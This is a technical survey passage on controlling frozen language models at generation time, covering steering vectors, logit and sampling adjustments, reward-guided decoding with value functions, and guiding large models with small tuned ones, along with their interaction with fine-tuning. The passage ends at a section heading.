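# Automatically generated inference-time control of language models and its interaction with training

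## How a language model can be controlled while it generates

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. A procedure then picks a token using those probabilities. Whoever runs the model can change this procedure, or the computation that produces the probabilities, without changing the weights. This is called inference-time control, and a model whose weights stay fixed is called a frozen model.

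Many such controls are fixed numbers that an engineer chooses. Researchers are trying to have machines find these numbers and, more recently, write whole control procedures. It is still unclear how far this can go and how further training of the model affects the controls.

### One token's path through the model

In a 32-layer model like the one in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), an embedding matrix turns each token of the prompt into a vector of 4,096 numbers. That vector is the start of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings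 of Transformer-based Language Models*, split each layer into an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the information now at the current position.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, $z(v)$. The softmax function makes them into probabilities:

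$$p(v) = \frac{\exp z(v)}{\sum_u \exp z(u)}$$

A sampler draws one token from $p$ and appends it to the text. The loop repeats until the sampler draws a stop token, the special marker that ends a response. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the one with logit 0 is the stop token. Their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Control can enter this loop at four places. The deepest is the activations. Because layers only ever add to the stream, an outsider can add to it too:

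$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the stream at some layer, $v$ is a steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The layer matters a great deal. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) reviews experiments in which vectors were optimised to make GPT-2, a small model, reproduce a given sentence. Vectors added in the middle layers recovered the sentences almost perfectly, with a BLEU score (a measure of textual overlap) of 99 to 100, compared with 34 for vectors added at the embedding and 7 at the output head. Strength also matters. In the same work, a sentiment vector left "the desserts were very bland" unchanged at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 but changed "bland" to "tasty" at 1.5. Strong steering in the opposite direction on another sentence produced "taste is bitter taste is bitter".

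Control can also be applied one step later, to the logits. Camargo (2026) gives the general form in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* as $z'(v) = z(v) + \lambda s(v)$, where $s$ is any scoring function and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Adding 2 to the stop token's logit in the example above raises its probability from 9% to 42%.

Sampling settings act on the whole distribution. Temperature divides every logit by a number $\tau$ before the softmax. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024) explains that sending $\tau$ to 0 yields greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and that values above 1 flatten the distribution towards uniform. In the example, $\tau = 2$ raises the stop token to 19% and $\tau = 0.5$ cuts it to under 2%, but no temperature changes the order of the three tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose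 probabilities add up to at least $p$. At $p = 0.9$ this excludes the stop token, so the response cannot end at that point.

The last place to apply control is outside the generation loop, where a search procedure generates several full or partial responses and chooses among them. The simplest case is best-of-N, which generates N responses and returns the one that a scorer rates highest. Search requires only the model's text output, whereas steering requires access to its internals. Welleck and colleagues note that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold even the next-token probabilities, so an outside customer can often do little more than set a temperature and run a search.

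### What a control policy is

A control policy is a rule that maps what can be observed during generation to a change in how the model generates. A full description of a policy must include what it observes, what it changes, and what its designer optimised it for.

A fixed temperature does not depend on any observation. *FineSteer* (2026) defines steering as a function from the prompt's activations to a vector, $v = f(h)$. This covers both a constant vector used for every query and one that varies by query. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a policy that depends only on the step count. The vector starts at full weight and fades as the response grows, so that it sets the direction of a chain of reasoning and then leaves the model to continue.

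As for what a policy is optimised for, the usual target has two parts, a reward for the wanted behaviour and a charge for straying from the reference model, which is the uncontrolled original. KL divergence is the standard measure of the straying:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $p$ puts more probability on outcomes that $q$ makes unlikely. If the reference model gives the stop token a 10% chance and the controlled model gives it 50%, with all other tokens grouped as one outcome, the divergence is 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37, so the order matters. The penalty is needed because a policy that optimizes only the reward can ruin the text, as the bitter taste example above suggests.

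### Keeping answers brief, at each place

Most people who have used a chatbot have wanted a shorter answer, and researchers have tried to produce one by intervening at every stage of the generation loop.

Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Say Less, Mean Better*, work on the logits. Their policy observes how many tokens the model has generated, how uncertain the next-token distribution is and whether the text has just reached the end of a sentence or a closed block. It changes only the stop token's score:

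$$z'(\text{stop}) = z(\text{stop}) + b \, g \, w \, \ell \, m$$

The factor $m$ is the gap between the scores of the top-scoring token and the stop token, so when the other factors multiply to 1, the stop token's score equals the top score and greedy decoding can end. The factor $\ell$ rises from 0 to 1 as the response lengthens, $g$ depends on the uncertainty, $w$ is a constant (1.1), and $b$ is 1 at a proper boundary and 0 elsewhere. Without safeguards, the boost saved 32.6% of tokens on three models but cut off 59.3% of answers. The full system, which also includes an instruction in the prompt to answer in about 200 words, saved 47.6% and cut off none of 990 answers. The average score from a judge model fell from 8.42 to 8.04 out of 10.

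Most of that saving comes from the instruction, which saved 45.3% by itself. This is because a policy that acts only on the stop token can end a response early under greedy decoding but cannot reword it, so its output is always the beginning of the longer answer.

Activation steering can shorten a model's responses. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) ran five models on prompts that ask for brief answers and on prompts that draw long ones, and subtracted the average activations of one set from those of the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction $d$ for brevity. They then amplified the component of the residual stream $h$ along $d$, using $h' = h + a\,d(d^\top h)$. They chose a separate strength $a$ for each layer to shorten responses while keeping KL divergence low, since a uniform strength of 1 had produced degenerate text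 in early trials. Mean length fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7 on prompts that already asked for a very brief summary. Because the operation is linear, they could also write it permanently into the weights, which is called embedded steering.

The only sampling setting that directly controls length is a hard cap on the number of tokens, but temperature affects it indirectly. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, sometimes fall into loops. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid these loops. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits per weight averaged 10,248 tokens at temperature 0 and 7,325 at 0.6, and its accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0%. A higher temperature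 shortens answers that loop but probably does little for those that are merely wordy. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) attributes looping to errors in learning that a higher temperature masks but does not fix.

Search can shorten a model's reasoning by sampling several responses and choosing a short one. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 responses per question from four reasoning models. For one 49-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the response with the shortest reasoning averaged 7,083 thinking tokens and was right 63.4% of the time, compared with 12,270 tokens and 47.7% for a randomly chosen response. Their simplest method runs k responses in parallel and stops them all as soon as one has finished thinking. It used up to 40% fewer thinking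 tokens than majority voting, which runs every response to the end and returns the most common answer. Majority voting is an easy baseline to beat if the aim is to save compute, because the operator still generates k partial responses to show the user one short one.

### Four degrees of automation

In hand-set control, a person chooses both the rule and its numbers. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the documentation of a widely used software library, lists dozens of such rules. One raises the stop token's score exponentially after a chosen position. In the documentation's example, a growth factor of 1.6 cuts the sentence off after "which", while 1.01 lets it finish. The logit policy of Alyosify and colleagues is also mostly hand-set, although they based its length thresholds on typical response lengths for development questions. People often choose steering strengths by trial and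 error. According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), common practice is a compute-intensive grid search that generates a full response for every candidate value.

In fitted control, a person names one behaviour and supplies examples or a reward, and an algorithm finds the vector, weights or schedule that produces it. The brevity steering of Glass and colleagues is an example. To steer the model towards refusing harmful requests instead, they had to find a new direction and new strengths. A fair test of a fitted policy uses held-out prompts, which played no part in fitting or selecting it.

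In generated control, developers train a network to turn a description of a desired behaviour into a control, such as a steering vector, without fitting anything to that particular behaviour. For example, a generator trained on hundreds of other behaviours might receive the words "answer in one sentence" and return a vector for brevity. Testing such a generator requires behaviours that were held out of its training, since new prompts alone are not enough. The generator should also be compared with prompting, because the same description could go directly into the prompt.

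A program written by another language model can also control generation. To shorten answers, the program might generate four, discard any that skip part of the question, and return the shortest of the rest. Unlike a single vector, a program can act at several points in the generation loop and choose its next step based on what it finds. It can also overfit to the tasks that the model that wrote it used for trial runs, so it has to be tested on other tasks.

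How automated a control method is does not depend on where it acts. For example, a person can pick a steering strength by eye, and a trained network can adjust the temperature at every token.

### Training, the other way to change behaviour

A pretrained model has learned only to continue text from a very large corpus. Asked a question, it may well produce a list of further questions, because text on the web often runs that way. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to respond as an assistant. That training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of example responses $y$ to prompts $x$ by minimising

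$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$.

Preference optimisation often follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model $\pi$ towards the highest value of

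$$\mathbb{E}\, r(x,y) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

This is the two-part target from before, with $r$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the price of straying from the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, and it has an exact solution that inference-time methods can try to approximate directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It trains on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and widens the gap between them relative to the reference model:

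$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Any of these methods can train all the weights or only a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds, $W' = W + BA$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA with rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

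Training can also make answers brief. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) explains that simply adding a length penalty to the SFT loss fails because the example responses are fixed text. Their length does not depend on the weights, so the penalty provides no gradient. The paper instead adds a loss term that raises the stop token's probability at every position past a token budget. Alyosify and colleagues raise the same token's score from outside the model during generation. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen-2.5 models on the shortest of several reasoning chains per question, which shortened the models' reasoning and improved their accuracy.

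Inference-time control and training are more alike than their names suggest. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as versions of one operation on a layer, with LoRA changing the weight matrix and an added steering vector changing only the constant bias term. Once written into the weights, the brevity edit of Glass and colleagues is a rank-one change to a matrix, the smallest change LoRA can make. Camargo proves that a suitable logit policy can reproduce any target distribution that uses only tokens to which the frozen model already gives nonzero probability. An observer who sees only outputs therefore cannot tell control from training. The hard part is finding the target distribution, which the proof assumes is already known.

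If training and control can do the same job, using them together raises three questions. One is whether control adds anything to training. Most experiments cannot show this because they steer a model that is already instruction-tuned and never vary the training. Glass and colleagues did vary it, starting from a baseline mean length of 107.8 tokens. RLHF alone reduced the mean to 95.9, steering alone to 60.7, and steering followed by RLHF to 59.4. The combination was therefore 36.5 tokens shorter than RLHF alone but only 1.3 shorter than steering alone, though this RLHF run was not aimed at brevity.

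Control survived later supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in three of the steered models, which kept all of the effect or more, but SOLAR-10.7B went back to its original length. The average length after SFT, 68.6 tokens, does not show this difference.

There is little evidence on whether control over brevity holds as models grow. Alyosify and colleagues tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Glass and colleagues tested none larger than 14 billion. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports steady, predictable steering on models of up to 70 billion, but warns that steering too strongly makes the text less fluent. Size can change the result. The temperature setting that cut more than a quarter of the tokens from the compressed Qwen3-32B cut only 4% from the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family, which looped on more than 90% of its answers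 either way. However, heavy compression may have damaged the smaller model more.

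## Reweighting tokens by predicted reward

The RLHF objective can also define a control policy for a frozen model, because its exact solution is a simple formula for the probability of each response. Following this formula one token at a time is difficult because the rest of the response is not yet known.

### The best distribution over whole responses

For a fixed prompt, the objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model:

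$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalised responses, finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative for each response $y$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta + \mu = 0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\mu$ are the same for every response, they only affect the overall scale. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

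$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In words, multiply each response's probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalise. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum.

Suppose a model can give three answers, each one token long, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
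|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 1.49 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Expected reward rises from 0.41 to 0.57. The divergence is 0.16 nats, so the objective is 0.49. Always answering B would give a reward of 0.8 but a divergence of 1.20 nats, so the objective would be 0.20, lower than the 0.41 from leaving the model unchanged. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the penalty for divergence, and at $\beta = 0.1$ B's probability would be 98%.

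### Why tokens need a value function

With one-token answers, the program can look up every reward. A real response may run to hundreds of tokens, and the model has to choose the first one before there is a response to score. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give the rule that reproduces $\pi^*$ exactly:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{V_{\text{soft}}(x,\, y_{\le t})/\beta}$$

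$$V_{\text{soft}}(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid x, y_{\le t}\right]$$

The expectation is over every way the reference model might complete the text. The number of possible completions grows exponentially with length, so in practice a value function has to estimate the expectation.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, estimate something simpler, the plain expected reward if the reference model writes the rest:

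$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{\le t}]$$

They also change the objective to penalize KL divergence separately at each token. The solution has the same form, $p_{\text{ref}}\, e^{V/\beta}$, and is exact for the per-token objective, but in general it does not reproduce $\pi^*$.

The two rules differ when the reward after a token varies across completions. Suppose every completion after a "safe" token earns 0.5, while completions after a "risky" token earn 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both tokens have an expected reward of 0.5, so Controlled Decoding favors neither. At $\beta = 0.5$, their soft values are 0.5 and 0.72. If the two tokens start out equally likely, the exact rule picks the risky one 61% of the time, because later steering will make the completion that earns 1 more likely than it is now. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes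 expected reward as a linear approximation to the soft value. The approximation is good when control is weak (large $\beta$) and gets worse as control gets stronger. At $\beta = 5$, the risky token's soft value is only 0.525.

### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues trained a network $V_\theta$ that reads the prompt and the response so far and outputs one number. Their first method adapts an earlier one called FUDGE. It samples a full response from the reference model, scores it, and trains the network to predict that score from every prefix:

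$$L_{\text{FUDGE}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_t \big(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

One response's score is a noisy target, but over many samples the loss is lowest at the average, which is the expected reward. The second method, CD-Q, uses the fact that a prefix's value equals the average value one token later. Its training target is

$$v_t = \sum_z p_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\, V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}, z)$$

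and, for a finished response, the reward itself. CD-Q can learn from text that another model wrote, though it still needs the reference model's next-token probabilities.

There are two ways to use the trained network. Token-wise control adds $V_\theta/\beta$ to each candidate token's log-probability, then samples the next token. Block-wise control samples K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats until the response ends. This method applies best-of-N to each block, so a reader can see the first block before the model generates the rest.

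The experiments used a small Google model, PaLM 2-XXS. When the reward was response length, block-wise control with K = 6 did about as well as best-of-50. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, token-wise control barely improved on the baselines, and block-wise control improved a good deal but still fell short of best-of-N. One likely reason is that the value function was not accurate enough. Used as a classifier, it picked the preferred response in about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model.

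This is fitted control in the previous section's terms, since each reward needs its own training run. However, a trained value function can be reused. Mudgal and colleagues applied one to larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, and it still performed on a par with best-of-N. They also combined two value functions at generation time, subtracting a length score from a helpfulness score to keep responses from getting longer as they became more helpful. This reduced the gain in helpfulness.

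### Two ways to avoid training a value function

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use an ordinary reward model, of the kind RLHF trains to grade finished responses. At each step they append each of the k most likely tokens to the unfinished text and score the result:

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, r(x, y_{<t}, v)$$

The first term is the language model's score for the token, and the weight $w$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. With k = 10 and $w$ = 1.5, a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B got 19.56% more reward than with greedy decoding. The same reward model both steered and scored the text, so GPT-4's ratings are more informative. GPT-4 rated the steered response at least as good as the greedy one in 64.33% of comparisons. Generating each token requires k reward-model evaluations.

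In *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), a model already tuned by preference optimisation completes the response from each of 10 candidate tokens, and a reward model scores each full response. The method then reweights the tuned model's token probabilities by exp(score/β). If that model was tuned for a different reward, the method corrects each score by how much more or less likely a model tuned for the intended reward would have been to write that ending.

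This overestimates the soft value, whereas Controlled Decoding underestimates it. In the example above, an optimally tuned model would reach the risky token's good ending 88% of the time, so the estimate would be 0.88, compared with a soft value of 0.72 and an expected reward of 0.5. The estimate omits the KL penalty for reaching the good ending so often.

GPT-4 rated the results at least as good as those of ARGS on the untuned model in 72% to 87% of comparisons. Against Controlled Decoding the figure was 65% to 67%, but the version tested was approximate and had no trained value function. At ten continuations per token, a 200-token response would need 2,000 continuations.

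### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 methods steer one model at every token. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) instead switches between several tuned models. At each step, every model proposes tokens. For each token, *Collab* estimates the reward if the model that proposed it finished the response, subtracts a KL penalty, and picks the token with the highest score. Its average reward was up to 1.56 times that of the best earlier decoding method, and GPT-4 rated its responses at least as good in up to 71.89% of comparisons. Switching between two similar models performed poorly, so the gain depends on having models with different strengths. Each extra model also adds candidates to evaluate.

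Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, instead steered fewer tokens. Their policy measures the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. If the entropy is above a threshold, a value model scores the 10 most likely tokens and the program reweights them. Otherwise, the frozen model generates the next token without steering. Using entropy to choose which tokens to steer worked better than choosing them at random, by position or from attention patterns, and a threshold of about 1.0 was close to best across models.

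They also changed how the value model learns. The FUDGE loss pushes every prefix towards the same final score, and their version of it produced nearly constant values after the first few tokens. The new loss asks only that the average prediction over a response match its reward $R$:

$$L = \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x,y)\Big)^2$$

The table gives reward-model scores for Qwen3-1.7B with every token steered, on prompts that request something harmful and on ordinary instructions.

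| Source of the token scores | Harmful requests | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | −6.47 | 1.81 |
| ARGS | −3.51 | −9.57 |
| Transfer Q | −4.52 | −2.94 |
| Value model, every prefix matched to the reward | 12.99 | 3.13 |
| Value model, average matched to the reward | 16.25 | 5.53 |

Both 2024 shortcuts made ordinary answers worse than no steering. The theory behind the winning loss is weaker than its results, because many different sets of token values have the same average, so a low loss does not guarantee that any single value is an expected reward. Hu and colleagues checked this by inserting "Banana elephant purple." into responses. The new model's values dropped sharply wherever the phrase appeared, while values learned with the older loss dropped sharply only at the start of a response. The new value model is therefore good at detecting bad passages, which may be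 enough for steering.

With the gate on, most models did best when the program steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, rated the steered base version of Qwen3-1.7B at 8.17 out of 10 on harmful requests, up from 3.27 without steering and above the official instruction-tuned version's 5.61. On ordinary instructions, the score rose only from 6.66 to 6.97. Llama-3.2-3B also improved but stayed well behind its instruction-tuned version, scoring 5.33 against 9.04 on harmful requests and 6.25 against 7.37 on ordinary instructions. Hu and colleagues attribute the shortfall on ordinary instructions to the base model's poor fluency.

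Steering every token with a value model as large as the language model takes about 10 times as much compute as ordinary generation. Steering only 20% of tokens takes about twice as much and gives quality similar to best-of-8. On Qwen3-1.7B, combining sparse steering with best-of-N cut generation time from 58.5 to 10.7 seconds at matched quality, but used about twice the memory.

In all of these methods, the designer still sets the strength of control by hand. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) derives the strength from a minimum expected value $c$ that the designer sets. The solution is the same exponential reweighting, with a strength $\lambda_t$ at each token that is just large enough to reach $c$. If the reference model already meets the minimum, $\lambda_t$ is zero. The designer still has to choose $c$, but a minimum level of predicted safety is easier to reason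 about than a multiplier.

Reward guidance also works with diffusion language models, which fill in a whole block of text over several passes instead of writing left to right. In *FastGuide* (2026), guiding them sequentially gained 0.6 to 1.0 reward points over unguided best-of-N but took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long. The paper's faster method runs 2.8 to 4.4 times as fast as sequential guidance and stays within 0.75 points of its reward, though in the worst case that loss could cancel most of the gain.

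### Scoring unfinished text

ARGS uses a reward model to score partial responses, which the model was not trained to do. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model trained only on full responses may assign any value to a partial one. For example, it could score every prefix at zero and still rank full responses perfectly, in which case steering with it would have no effect until the last token.

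They remedy this by training the reward model on prefixes. If people preferred response 1 to response 2, the first i tokens of response 1 count as preferred to the first i tokens of response 2. Many of these labels will be wrong, since two responses can begin equally well, but with enough data the score reflects how likely a prefix is to lead to the preferred response. On summaries from GPT2-large, average reward rose from 1.57 with ARGS to 2.36, close to the 2.41 of a model trained with reinforcement learning. On dialogue with Llama-2-7B it rose only from −0.97 to −0.88, which is within the error, and best-of-10 reached 0.17. The added computation depends on the size of the reward model relative to the language model. With a reward model about a twentieth the size of Llama-2-7B, the method added 0.47 times the base computation, compared with 9 times for best-of-10.

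*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead trains the reward model to give a prefix the score of its best possible completion. The soft value approaches this score as $\beta$ approaches zero, so the method suits strong control but probably scores prefixes too high when control is weak.

### Errors that compound

A value function can be nearly right at every token and still produce the wrong distribution over responses. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a reference model that generates the letters a, b and c at random and a reward that forbids c. The correct result is an even mix of a and b. Suppose the value estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a. The letter a then appears 52.4% of the time. This bias would be hard to detect in 10 letters, but 10,000 letters would contain about 5,238 a's, whereas correct sampling gives an average of 5,000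 with a standard deviation of 50. In their second example, the value function lags by one token. It is never wrong by more than a factor of two, yet steering with it has no effect because it gives every candidate for the next token the same score.

A program that can erase tokens can use information it gets after choosing them. At each step, the VGB algorithm either adds a token or erases the last one. It adds a token with weight $p_{\text{ref}} \times \hat V$, where $\hat V$ is the estimate of $\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$ after that token, and erases with weight equal to $\hat V$ for the current text. If the program can compute the true reward of a finished response, and the estimates are never off by more than a constant factor, the distribution of finished responses converges to $\pi^*$.

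Backtracking is slow because the number of steps grows at least with the square of the response length, so a 100-token response could take on the order of 10,000 steps. In practice, Rohatgi and colleagues stop at the first finished response, which is faster but loses the guarantee. In one of their small tests, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function. Backtracking cut the error in the distribution of lengths from 92.2 to 69.8 and made no clear difference to the variety of types.

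They also prove that errors do not build up if the value function is exactly right for some reward, even a slightly wrong one. Training a network by regression does not ensure this. Value functions derived from a language model's own token probabilities meet the condition automatically. This helps explain why methods such as GenARM, which builds its reward from token probabilities, can work well token by token.

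### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

Even a perfect value function only predicts the reward model's score, which is an imperfect measure of what people want. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) demonstrates the resulting over-optimisation by running ARGS on Qwen3-8B at strengths from 0.5 to 2. There was no sign of it at 0.5, but at higher strengths the reward model's score rose while GPT-4 preferred the responses less often. Khanov and colleagues had already found a different failure, in which too large a weight makes the text less coherent and eventually lowers the reward model's own score. That failure is easy to spot, unlike over-optimisation, which can't be detected from the optimised reward alone.

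One remedy is to cap the reward at each token, which limits how much any one token can gain. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, a tight enough cap prevented the effect even at high strengths. Another remedy is to stop optimizing before quality declines. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true quality under best-of-N rises with N and then falls, and offers an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find the peak. Using it still requires some measure of true quality.

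Steering fewer tokens also seems to help. When Hu and colleagues steered every token, raising the strength could make ordinary answers much worse, while sparse steering tolerated higher strengths. They attribute this partly to noise in the value model, which does less damage when fewer tokens are steered.

Another option is to use several reward models together. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains theoretically why this reduces the loss. A response then has to exploit a flaw that the models share, though reward models trained on the same preference data may well share many flaws.

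## Guiding a large model with small tuned models

A pair of ordinary language models can take the place of a reward model or value function. One is a small model before tuning, and the other is the same model after it. Tuning 7 billion parameters is much cheaper than tuning 70 billion, and many small tuned models are free to download. Logit arithmetic measures how tuning changed the small model's logits and adds that change to the logits of a large untuned model:

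$$z'(v) = z_L(v) + \alpha\,\big[z_+(v) - z_-(v)\big]$$

Here $z_L$ comes from the large model, $z_+$ from the small tuned model (the guide model) and $z_-$ from the small untuned one. The strength $\alpha$ is usually 1. All three models receive the same text at every step.

### Why the difference acts as a reward

The optimum from the previous section turns a reward into a tuned model. Solving it for the reward instead gives

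$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it does not affect which response scores higher. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, use this to treat any tuned model as the optimum for some reward, whatever method tuned it. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the reward splits into one term per token:

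$$r(x,y) = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{p_+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \text{constant}$$

When the large model is the reference and $\beta$ is the same, the strength cancels and the next-token probability is proportional to $p_L(v)\,p_+(v)/p_-(v)$. This is the logit formula with $\alpha = 1$.

For the small model, each term in the sum is exactly the change in soft value from adding the token, so it already accounts for the rest of the response. However, this assumes that the small untuned model would write the rest. A large model would continue differently, so the token-by-token rule is only approximate for the large model.

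Suppose a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The example is from Mitchell and colleagues, but the numbers are invented.

| Next token | Large, untuned | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Ratio of small models | Product | Large, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Beijing | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

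The large model would probably answer with a year, and the small tuned model with the wrong city. Both small models assign Beijing a higher probability than Paris, so most of that error cancels in the ratio, while the tendency to answer "where" with a place remains. At $\alpha = 2$, the probability of the year falls below 1%, but the probability of Beijing rises from 10% to 13% because some of the error does not cancel.

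### From toxicity to whole chat models

In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used the formula to make GPT-2 less toxic. They tuned both small models, an "expert" on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. With the smallest guides, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52.0% to 11.8%. Guides as large as the base model did no better (12.8%), though their text was more fluent. Human raters comparing single continuations saw a smaller difference, judging the guided text less toxic 10% more often than the reverse.

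Mitchell and colleagues added the derivation above and applied the formula to general chat models, a method they called emulated fine-tuning. Across three model families, a large untuned model with a small guide achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factuality that came from replacing the small tuned model with a large tuned one. It gained less in helpfulness, which depended more on the size of the tuned model. GPT-4 scored the responses and agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether a response contained a factual error. When the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements themselves, they mostly sided with GPT-4.

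*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) called the method proxy-tuning and compared it with direct tuning on standard benchmarks. With the 7B chat and base versions of Llama 2 as the small models, proxy-tuning closed 91% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 13B models, and 88% at 70B. These averages overstate the method's benefit, because anyone who uses it already has the small tuned model. The last column below measures progress from the small tuned model's performance.

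| Test | 7B tuned | 70B untuned | 70B guided | 70B tuned | Gap closed from 70B untuned | Gap closed from 7B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| Maths word problems | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |

When the models answered misleading questions in their own words, the guided 70B model scored 85.1%, compared with 79.6% for the directly tuned one. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may damage some of what a model learned in pretraining, while guidance leaves it intact.

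The method seems to transfer style and approach better than skill. In the maths answers, guidance raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on the left side of equations, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, where it states the result. In answers to misleading questions, the tokens that gained the most probability included "Here", "Additionally" and "While".

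### GenARM

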